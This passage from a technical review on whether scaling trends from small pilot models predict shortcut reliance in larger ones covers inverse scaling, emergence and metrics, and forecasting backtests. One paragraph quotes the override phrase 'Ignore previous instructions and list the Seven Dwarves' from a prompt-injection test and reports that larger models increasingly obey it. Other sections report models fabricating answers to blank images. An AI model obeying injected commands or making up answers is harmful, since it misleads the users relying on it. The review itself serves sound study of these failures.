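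Developers can look for one of these causes by comparing each pilot's accuracy on the exceptions in its training data with its accuracy on new exceptions. If both rise with size, the models are probably learning the core feature. If only accuracy on the training exceptions rises, they are probably memorizing. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 87.6% to 100% in training but fell from 74.4% to below 40% on the test set. Developers can detect memorization this way only if some of the pilots are large enough to start memorizing.

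## Reversals and sudden onsets in released models

Some families of language models get worse at a task as model size increases, then improve past a certain size. A developer who fits a trend to the smaller models will predict the wrong direction for the larger ones. Most of the evidence comes from models that companies built for other purposes. These models cover a much wider range of sizes than the controlled experiments, but each family usually has only a few sizes, which may have been trained differently.

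### A contest for tasks that larger models fail

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, along with results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers then tested the entries on other model families, including private ones, to check that entrants had not tailored their questions to GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, since a wrong answer key would make better models look worse. For every winning task, these people's answers matched the key on at least 98% of the sample.

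The organizers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, all of them third prizes. They gave no higher prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the declines:

- **Strong prior:** the model repeats what it memorized in training instead of following the prompt.
- **Unwanted imitation:** the model copies mistakes that are common in human writing.
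- **Distractor task:** the model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- **Misleading examples:** the prompt contains worked examples that are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

The last column of the table gives results from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested Google's PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. A U-shaped trend falls and then rises.

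| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol such as π | Strong prior | Falling |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Strong prior | Falling |
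| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often reject | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | Falling |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | Falling |
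| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Misleading examples | Rising |

The contest rewarded inverse scaling, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

### Distractors and misleading examples

The distractor and misleading-example tasks test shortcuts most directly, because each contains a cue that usually leads to the right answer but here leads to the wrong one. In NeQA, the cue is an association between words. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models answered roughly at random, but in many families accuracy fell below chance once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. The larger models had apparently learned to connect beagles with dogs but still ignored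 the "not".

In Sig Figs, models have to round numbers such as 93786.33378597 to two significant figures. The right option is 94000, and the wrong one is 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places. Every model family started at chance, and most fell well below it.

In the Pattern Match Suppression task, models must continue "A, B, A, B, A" so that the sequence alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. The right answer is another A. The smallest models in most families sometimes chose it, perhaps because they were worse at following the pattern, but almost all the larger ones scored zero. In the Into the Unknown task, models read a short story and choose which of two facts would help explain an event. Larger models increasingly chose the fact that repeated something in the story, a bias that resembles contextual entrainment.

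Hindsight Neglect puts the shortcut in the prompt, which describes ten bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. In all ten, good bets won money and bad bets lost it, so the result predicts the label perfectly. The final question describes someone who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and won. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so it was a bad decision, but a model that relies on the result will call it good. Models started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² operations.

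Repetitive Algebra is a poorer test of shortcuts. Nine of its worked examples have the same answer as the final question, and the last example has a different one. A model can therefore get the question right without solving anything by copying the most common answer, though not by copying the most recent one. PaLM's rising accuracy on this task could come from better algebra or from a different shortcut.

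### When the trends turned

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance followed a U-shaped trend on six of the 11 tasks, falling and then rising with size. It kept falling on four tasks and improved throughout on one. A developer who extended the decline on those six tasks would have wrongly predicted that larger models would do worse.

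The recoveries were often incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. Each task also has results for only four model sizes, which is too few to locate its turning point with much precision.

A sharper reversal occurred on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same model family, since OpenAI may have changed more than its size. GPT-4 also did well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Recovery on one task therefore did not reliably predict recovery on another.

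The Prompt Injection task requires a model to repeat or capitalize a sentence such as "Ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves" without obeying it. Loss on the correct output fell until training used about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every model family. Small models could not yet copy reliably, medium ones could, and larger ones began to follow the command. A reversal in this direction is more dangerous than the opposite, because pilots below the turning point would have suggested that the problem was going away.

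### Two tasks in competition

Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped trends occur when a prompt contains both a real task and an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither, medium models can do only the distractor task, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

An invented example shows how this would affect a forecast. Suppose a test has two possible answers, and the distractor always leads to the wrong one. A model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

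conflict accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = ½ + (t − d)/2

| Model | Real task (t) | Distractor task (d) | Guesses | Conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Medium | 8% | 70% | 22% | 19% |
| Large | 85% | 5% | 10% | 90% |

If each model is ten times as large as the one before, a straight line through the first two accuracies predicts an impossible −7% for the large model. A straight line on the probit scale predicts about 5%. The large model scores 90%, about 85 percentage points above the better forecast.

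The forecast fails partly because accuracy combines two trends. A score of 45% could come from a model that mostly guesses, like the small one here, or from one that does the real task on 45% of questions and the distractor task on the other 55%. A developer can separate these cases with a second test on which the distractor leads to the right answer, such as bets whose results match their odds. Accuracy on that matched test is ½ + (t + d)/2, so

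t = matched accuracy + conflict accuracy − 1

d = matched accuracy − conflict accuracy

The medium model would score 89% on the matched test, which gives t = 8% and d = 70%. The rise in t from 0% to 8% is an early sign that the real task is becoming possible, but a straight line through those values would predict only 16% for the large model. The method also assumes that guesses are unbiased and that models do the two tasks at the same rates on both tests. Wei and colleagues warn that the real task and the distractor may interact in more complex ways.

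Their prompting experiments give the explanation some support. They added one solved example to each prompt, which should make the real task easier to identify. The trends were then U-shaped or flat on the three falling tasks scored by accuracy and on Prompt Injection, which they scored by loss. The largest PaLM model improved on all four tasks.

But the explanation does not fit every task in the contest. On Redefine, the smallest model in every family scored above chance. On Modus Tollens, small models outside the PaLM and GPT-4 families scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a small change in a model's preference for "Yes" or "No" could change nearly the whole score at once. The trend may therefore reflect answer preferences more than logical ability.

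### Sudden onsets and the choice of metric

A behavior is called emergent if it is nearly absent in small models and appears over a narrow range of sizes. Emergence is a problem for pilot studies because shortcut reliance could seem absent at every size the pilot can test and then appear in the large model, or seem complete and then vanish. Researchers disagree about how often these jumps reflect real changes in models.

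Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns credit only if all L digits are right. Then

accuracy = p^L

As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on a five-digit answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test set makes the first part of the trend look even flatter, because a model with 3% accuracy will often get none of 20 questions right.

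They tested this account on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into smooth trends. Even when whole answers were scored, larger test sets showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the right option the highest probability.

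The second metric is the one that most conflict tests use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how it can create a jump when a hidden score rises with the logarithm of model size and the test reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. In a conflict test, the hidden score could be the log-odds of the right answer over the shortcut answer. For example, suppose these are the same for every question and rise by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in size:

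| Parameters | Log-odds of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −3.5 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 billion | −2.0 | 12% | 0% |
| 10 billion | −0.5 | 38% | 0% |
| 100 billion | 1.0 | 73% | 100% |

A developer who recorded only accuracy on the first three models would predict total reliance on the shortcut in the fourth, but a line through the log-odds of those three models would predict the fourth correctly. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most jumps, developers should record the probabilities of both answers and use large test sets.

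A threshold can turn a gradual rise in the probability of the right answer into a sudden jump in accuracy. But on a two-answer question, it cannot make a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one while that probability is rising. Harsh metrics are therefore a better explanation for sudden onsets than for the reversals in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The Prompt Injection task also reversed when the organizers measured it by loss, which has no threshold, although part of the rise in loss could come from larger models becoming more confident in wrong outputs.

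### Jumps that smoother metrics do not remove

Later studies found some jumps that remain when the metric changes, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of text. On exam questions and math problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same onset appeared on two sets of exam questions when performance was measured by the probability of the right answer, which is a smooth metric.

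Another smooth metric, the Brier score, was harder to interpret. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. It started to improve before the threshold, which could look like early progress. But a model can improve its Brier score without gaining any knowledge, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. A smooth metric is useful for forecasting shortcut reliance only if it tracks the choice between the shortcut and the right answer.

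Du and colleagues found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve of performance against loss and began to beat chance at the same loss. Their smaller training runs, on at most 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), stayed near chance on these tests. Training a small pilot model for much longer might therefore reveal a behavior that a short run would miss. However, Du and colleagues measured abilities rather than shortcuts, and kept the data and design fixed.

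Chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, a conflict test, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the training questions: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or move the first one, which is a shortcut. The rules produce different questions from sentences such as "My unicorn that can sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "can".

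With 80 seeds per size, most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the shortcut and scored 0%. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A developer who trained one model of each size could see shortcut reliance disappear or become total, depending on the seed.

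The average over seeds can be misleading too. If nine in ten large models score 100% and one in ten scores 0%, the average is 90%, although no model scores near it. Five training runs would miss the bad outcome 59% of the time, and 20 runs would miss it 12% of the time. A developer who can train the large model only once needs to forecast the probability of each outcome, which takes many pilot runs at each size.

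When Zhao and colleagues trained models to add long numbers, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size, while the most common score jumped. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range even though the successful runs kept improving. Changes in how often training succeeds could therefore explain some U-shaped trends. The models in these tasks were small, so the results do not show how much random seeds matter for the largest language models.

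Other researchers question the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps on BIG-Bench. The score divides the total improvement by a typical change between neighboring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Together, they have an emergence score of 85/10 = 8.5, below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is a jump of 70 percentage points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, which a threshold in one metric would not explain.

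If some jumps are real, a developer needs not only a better metric but also pilots that have passed the onset, or at least enough runs to catch the first few successes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, the prompt or the subset of test examples changes, and whether it corresponds to a change in the model's internal mechanism. The first three checks take so little compute that a developer can run them on every pilot.

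### Opposite trends in vision-language models

A larger model can rely less on one shortcut while another failure becomes more common. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave each model 1,000 questions, each with its proper image, then repeated the questions with a black image instead. When the image is black, a model that uses it should answer that nothing is visible.

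They measured how much the model's output probabilities changed when the image disappeared. Two of their categories matter most here:

- **Language shortcut:** the probabilities hardly change, so the model is answering mainly from the words of the question.
- **Visual sycophancy:** the probabilities change substantially and the model registers that the image is blank, but it still makes up an answer.

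Despite its name, visual sycophancy does not involve pressure from a user. The table shows the share of questions in each category and the share on which the model made up an answer to the black image.

| Model | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Any made-up answer | Accuracy with the proper image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.7% | 40.1% | 40.4% | 73.5% |
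| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 21.2% | 34.3% | 45.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 90B | 34.7% | 48.0% | 76.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 75.8% |

Hong and Quan found that language shortcuts nearly disappeared in Qwen2.5-VL as model size increased, while visual sycophancy rose. An earlier version of their paper reported a much larger rise in visual sycophancy, from 72.4% to 95.3%, but they withdrew those figures because they had counted many refusals as made-up answers. The withdrawn figures still appear in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which surveys how safety problems change with scale.

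The larger Qwen2.5-VL model made up slightly fewer answers than the smaller one, despite the corrected rise in visual sycophancy. Visual sycophancy accounted for 99% of the larger model's made-up answers, compared with 56% of the smaller model's. Much of the rise therefore came from answers that would have been classed as language shortcuts, or as something else other than visual sycophancy, in the smaller model. The trend in made-up answers also depended on the replacement image. When the researchers used random noise instead of a black image, the share of made-up answers fell from 67.9% to 9.4% as model size increased.

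In Llama-3.2-Vision, by contrast, both failures became more common with size, as did made-up answers in general. In the newer Qwen3-VL models, both failures were rare at either size. Hong and Quan suspect that later training made the difference but could not separate its effect from that of other changes. The contrast between families is a reason for caution with observational scaling laws, which fit trends across many released models. Accuracy did not reveal this contrast, since it rose by less than 2 points from the smaller to the larger model in each family.

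Two sizes per family can show the direction of a trend but not its shape. The researchers also ran the 72B and 90B models at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have affected the results. The boundary between the two categories depends on a cutoff they chose, and across the cutoffs they tried, the overall share of visual sycophancy in nine models ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%.

Two opposite trends can add up to a reversal even if each is regular. Suppose one failure affects 30% of a small model's answers and shrinks as N^−0.5, and another affects 2% and grows as N^0.4, where N is size relative to the small model. The total is 32% for the small model, 14.5% for one ten times as large, 15.6% at 100 times and 32.6% at 1,000 times. Extrapolating a power law from the first two totals would give only 3% at 1,000 times.

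Canale proved a general version of this result for sums of power laws with positive coefficients. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total changes at the rate

d(slope) / d(ln N) = variance of the exponents

where each exponent counts in proportion to its share of the total. A variance cannot be negative, so the slope can only stay the same or rise. A fit to small models will therefore underestimate how fast the total grows in large ones, unless all the exponents are equal. Developers can avoid this error by fitting each shortcut separately, as long as they know what the shortcuts are and can detect them in the pilots.

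### CLIP and misleading backgrounds

CLIP models show clear signs of using image backgrounds, but there is little evidence on whether larger ones do so less. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested one CLIP model on Waterbirds. The model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Waterbirds images consist of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the change of background should explain most of the drop in accuracy for each type of bird.

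The most direct evidence on size comes from *From What to How* (2025), which looked for images that CLIP models confidently assign to the wrong class. It found more than 220 cases of four kinds: spurious visual cues, class names with more than one meaning, compound class names such as "Egyptian cat", and text in the image. It also measured how often a model scored a true image of a class higher than one of these misleading images. Larger CLIP models did better, but they were also better at separating true images from images of unrelated classes, so the improvement may reflect better general recognition rather than less use of spurious cues.

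The CounterAnimal photographs are less useful for settling the question, because their accuracy gap is a poor measure of reliance on the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues cannot be the only cause of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues add that the dataset's easy and hard groups depend on CLIP's accuracy. If so, a larger model could reduce the gap just by recognizing the animals in the hard group better. Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a dataset with controlled changes to the images, to measure reliance on spurious cues more directly.

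### Longer reasoning and other kinds of scale

A pilot and the final system can differ in more than size. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without changing any parameters. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that longer reasoning can increase reliance on misleading cues.

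In one experiment, models predicted students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time correlated most strongly with the true grades, at 0.73. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study time. With more reasoning, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, and their errors grew. When the prompt included examples of other students and their grades, the predictions still depended mainly on study time at every reasoning length.

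When the researchers asked for more reasoning and gave no examples, errors also grew for Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but shrank for Qwen3-32B. The other four models showed no clear trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid simple counting questions among irrelevant details. For example, a prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, and ask for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. That drop is weaker evidence that reasoning causes errors, because R1 determined the length itself and may have written more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning,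 R1 showed no such decline.

Models also used familiar wording as a shortcut. The researchers disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox, and models often tried to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize. Anyone who used the number of distractors to measure difficulty would have predicted the opposite trend.

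Longer reasoning and larger size can have different effects on the same task. Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling with longer reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Wei and colleagues had found that showing PaLM models of 8 billion parameters or more a worked example with written-out reasoning generally helped. On Modus Tollens, the example brought models of every size close to 100% accuracy.

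The amount of training data can also reverse a trend. McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic models through training, up to 400 billion tokens. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion tokens in all but the smallest model, where the drop came later. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose and then fell again during training. Adding examples to the prompt helped on that task at first, but accuracy declined at the two largest numbers of examples. The developer should therefore match pilots to the planned system's training, prompts and reasoning length, or vary each of these separately and measure its effect.

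## Forecasts checked against larger models

A backtest fits a trend to smaller models, then scores its predictions on larger models left out of the fit. This tests a forecast better than a high R² does, because a curve can fit every smaller model and still be wrong about a larger one. Most published backtests forecast ordinary abilities, such as answering exam questions. They show how well extrapolation works when the trend is fairly steady, which may not be true of shortcut reliance.

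### Forecasts from public benchmark scores

A public model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined about 100 public models from many families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, so the researchers replaced size with measured ability. Their method has four steps:

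1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks. The main analysis used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, math, programming and truthfulness.
2. Find a few weighted combinations of these scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one alone for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues interpret them as general ability, reasoning and programming.
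3. Test the weaker models on the new task, and fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates their errors to the three capability scores.
4. Put a stronger model's capability scores into the curve to predict its result on the new task.

The fitted curve is

task error = h / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's capability scores. The fit determines the weights β, the constant α and the maximum error h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1.

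In the main backtest, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on 30 trained with more. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than those based on training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers fitted the curve only to models trained with at most a quarter of the usual compute limit, because too many of the others already had nearly perfect scores.

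Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. The formulas then gave accurate predictions for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, results from weaker models predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that takes many actions to complete a task.

These results are strong evidence that some sudden improvements are predictable. However, step 4 requires the stronger model's benchmark scores, so the method predicts one test result from others for a model that already exists. To forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict the capability scores from compute. This extra step adds error, although general ability within a model family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

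The method also cannot forecast a U-shaped trend across a model family if all three capability scores change linearly with the logarithm of compute. In that case z does too, so the curve's predicted error can only rise or only fall across the family.

One of the eight benchmarks, TruthfulQA, resembles a conflict test. Many people answer its questions with a misconception, so a model that imitates frequent human claims will do badly. The table gives scores that Ruan and colleagues collected for the smallest and largest models in four families.

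| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 47.5% (70 million parameters) | 33.0% (12 billion) |
| OPT | 42.9% (125 million) | 35.4% (66 billion) |
| Llama | 34.3% (7 billion) | 43.4% (65 billion) |
| Qwen1.5 | 38.3% (0.5 billion) | 59.6% (72 billion) |

TruthfulQA scores fell with model size in the two older families and rose in the two newer ones, which had much more training text. A developer who forecast Qwen1.5 from the Pythia trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Ruan and colleagues used TruthfulQA to calculate the capability scores and did not forecast it, so their backtests do not show whether the method could have predicted this difference.

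Running such a forecast on a conflict test would take fairly little compute, since the forecasts stayed about as accurate when the researchers used only 12 of the 47 weaker models, chosen to represent a wide range of abilities. The method would suit shortcuts that any language model can learn from general text, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, but not a shortcut that exists only in a developer's own dataset, because the public models never trained on that data.

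### How often ordinary tasks scale smoothly

The four emergent tasks may have been unusually predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for smooth trends in 46 language tasks that an earlier research group had used. For each task, they checked whether scores closely followed a simple function of the model's loss on general text:

task score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

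Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend at all or jumped suddenly.

The 39% figure describes how well curves fit, so it does not mean that 61% of forecasts would fail. A sudden jump counts as irregular here, although Ruan and colleagues forecast several such jumps with a different curve. Conversely, a trend can look smooth in the available models and then bend in larger ones. The count mainly shows that developers should check for a smooth trend rather than assume one.

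The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, performance improved steadily across one group's models but changed direction across the other's. The groups' setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

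The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models did better when the models were matched by loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by loss on computer code. Comparisons of shortcut reliance at equal loss could reverse in a similar way, so measuring loss on several kinds of text is safer.

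### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Many forecasts use two stages, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors accumulate over the two stages, and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

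Q = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Suppose Q is 30% for one pilot and 45% for another with ten times the compute. The values of −ln(Q) are 1.20 and 0.80, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln(Q) by about 0.66. After another tenfold increase, −ln(Q) should be 0.53, which gives a Q of 59%.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with a consistent training recipe and models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs below a compute limit and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. They also tested a more flexible curve whose slope can change once. The table shows each curve's average error on the held-out runs, in percentage points.

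| Benchmark | Simple formula | Curve with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LAMBADA, completing a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Average errors of 2 to 3 points are small enough for many practical decisions. Each of the two curves was more accurate than the other on six of the 12 benchmarks, so a developer has good reason to try both.

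This result is compatible with the 39% figure because Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks, one controlled training recipe and a fairly short extrapolation. In the main test, the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A run with 6.7 times the compute had only about 2.6 times as many parameters. A model ten times as large as the largest pilot model would need 100 times the compute.

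Forecasts across larger gaps in compute have also succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also found that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth. A forecast for a whole benchmark could therefore miss a decline on the few questions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

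The simple formula must be changed before it can be used on a conflict test. Since A and α are positive, predicted accuracy always rises with compute. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those runs were noisy. On a two-answer conflict test, this rule would exclude every model that mainly follows the shortcut. A model with 19% accuracy would have a Q of −62%, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The log-odds of the right answer over the shortcut answer are easier to fit, because they can take any value and change in either direction.

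### Why fits to small models go wrong

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each model size because small models are hard to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries would therefore all miss this range 27% of the time for the smaller model and 0.5% of the time for the larger one.

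If models of every size get the same tuning effort, the smallest will usually fall furthest short of their best loss. This makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is, so the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. Other choices mattered less, though lowering the learning rate toward the end of training still greatly improved the forecasts. How the researchers counted parameters made little difference.

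Developers normally choose the tuning settings with the lowest ID loss, but on Waterbirds, the checkpoints with the best ID accuracy did not have the best OOD accuracy. It is therefore worth running the conflict test on several of the lowest-loss settings at each model size to see whether shortcut reliance varies among models with nearly the same loss.

Even with good tuning, forecasts are less reliable for models much larger than the pilots. Suppose one pilot is ten times as large as the other, and a developer uses a power law fitted to both to forecast a model 100 times as large as the larger pilot. If the smaller pilot's measurement is 5% too low and the larger pilot's is 5% too high, the forecast will be about 28% too high. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the general effect, in which uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithm of the distance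 from the pilots grows.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same effect in their own models when they fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the pilot sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the lowest possible loss. Small models are far from that limit, so they provide little information about it.

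This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differed in where they placed their normalization layers. When the researchers let each design have its own lowest possible loss, the fits predicted that one design would do better at large enough sizes. When they assumed the same lowest loss for both, the fits predicted that the other design would do better at every size. Both analyses used the same pilots, so the long-range conclusion depended on an assumption that the researchers could not test with those pilots.

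### Loss as a predictor when the data are fixed

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability if one trained for longer. Loss reflects both size and training, so it is often a better predictor than size alone when the pretraining data are fixed, as the loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest. They fitted each curve to 200 to 800 checkpoints. The curves were less accurate at high losses, which mostly came from models early in training, so pilot models trained very briefly may give poor forecasts even when loss is the predictor.

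Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in published results for Llama models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, most points from all four sizes fell on the same curve of performance against loss. The largest model was an exception early in training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

The rule requires the data to stay exactly the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. The rule may also be less reliable outside ordinary text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that chemical models' pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but in some settings loss alone did not predict results on later tasks.

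Loss on the correct answer, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues used for their tests, also doesn't measure shortcut reliance. Suppose two models give the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 30%. One gives the shortcut answer 25% and the other gives it 60%. Their losses are identical, but only the second model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the correct answer.

Models with equal training loss can also differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. Models that learned to turn statements into questions could fit the training data equally well and still score either 0% or 100% on the conflict test. Loss can help a developer compare pilot models of different sizes and training lengths, but the developer still has to measure shortcut reliance directly.

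### A proxy for skills that appear late

A small pilot model that cannot do a task may still show signs of learning it. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduces rBridge, a method for detecting such signs in reasoning tasks. Accuracy was useless for this on a set of difficult math problems, because a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall as it trained on more text, while the accuracy of larger models rose.

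With rBridge, a small model does not have to solve the problem. A much stronger model writes out its reasoning, and the developer measures how well the small model predicts each token of that text:

token score = −log(small model's probability for the token) × weight

Each token's weight depends on how confident the stronger model was in it. Koh and colleagues use this weighting to make the steps that matter for the solution count more than formatting. Reasoning written as ordinary prose is also closer to the small model's training text than the short answers in many benchmarks are, which makes the measurement less noisy.

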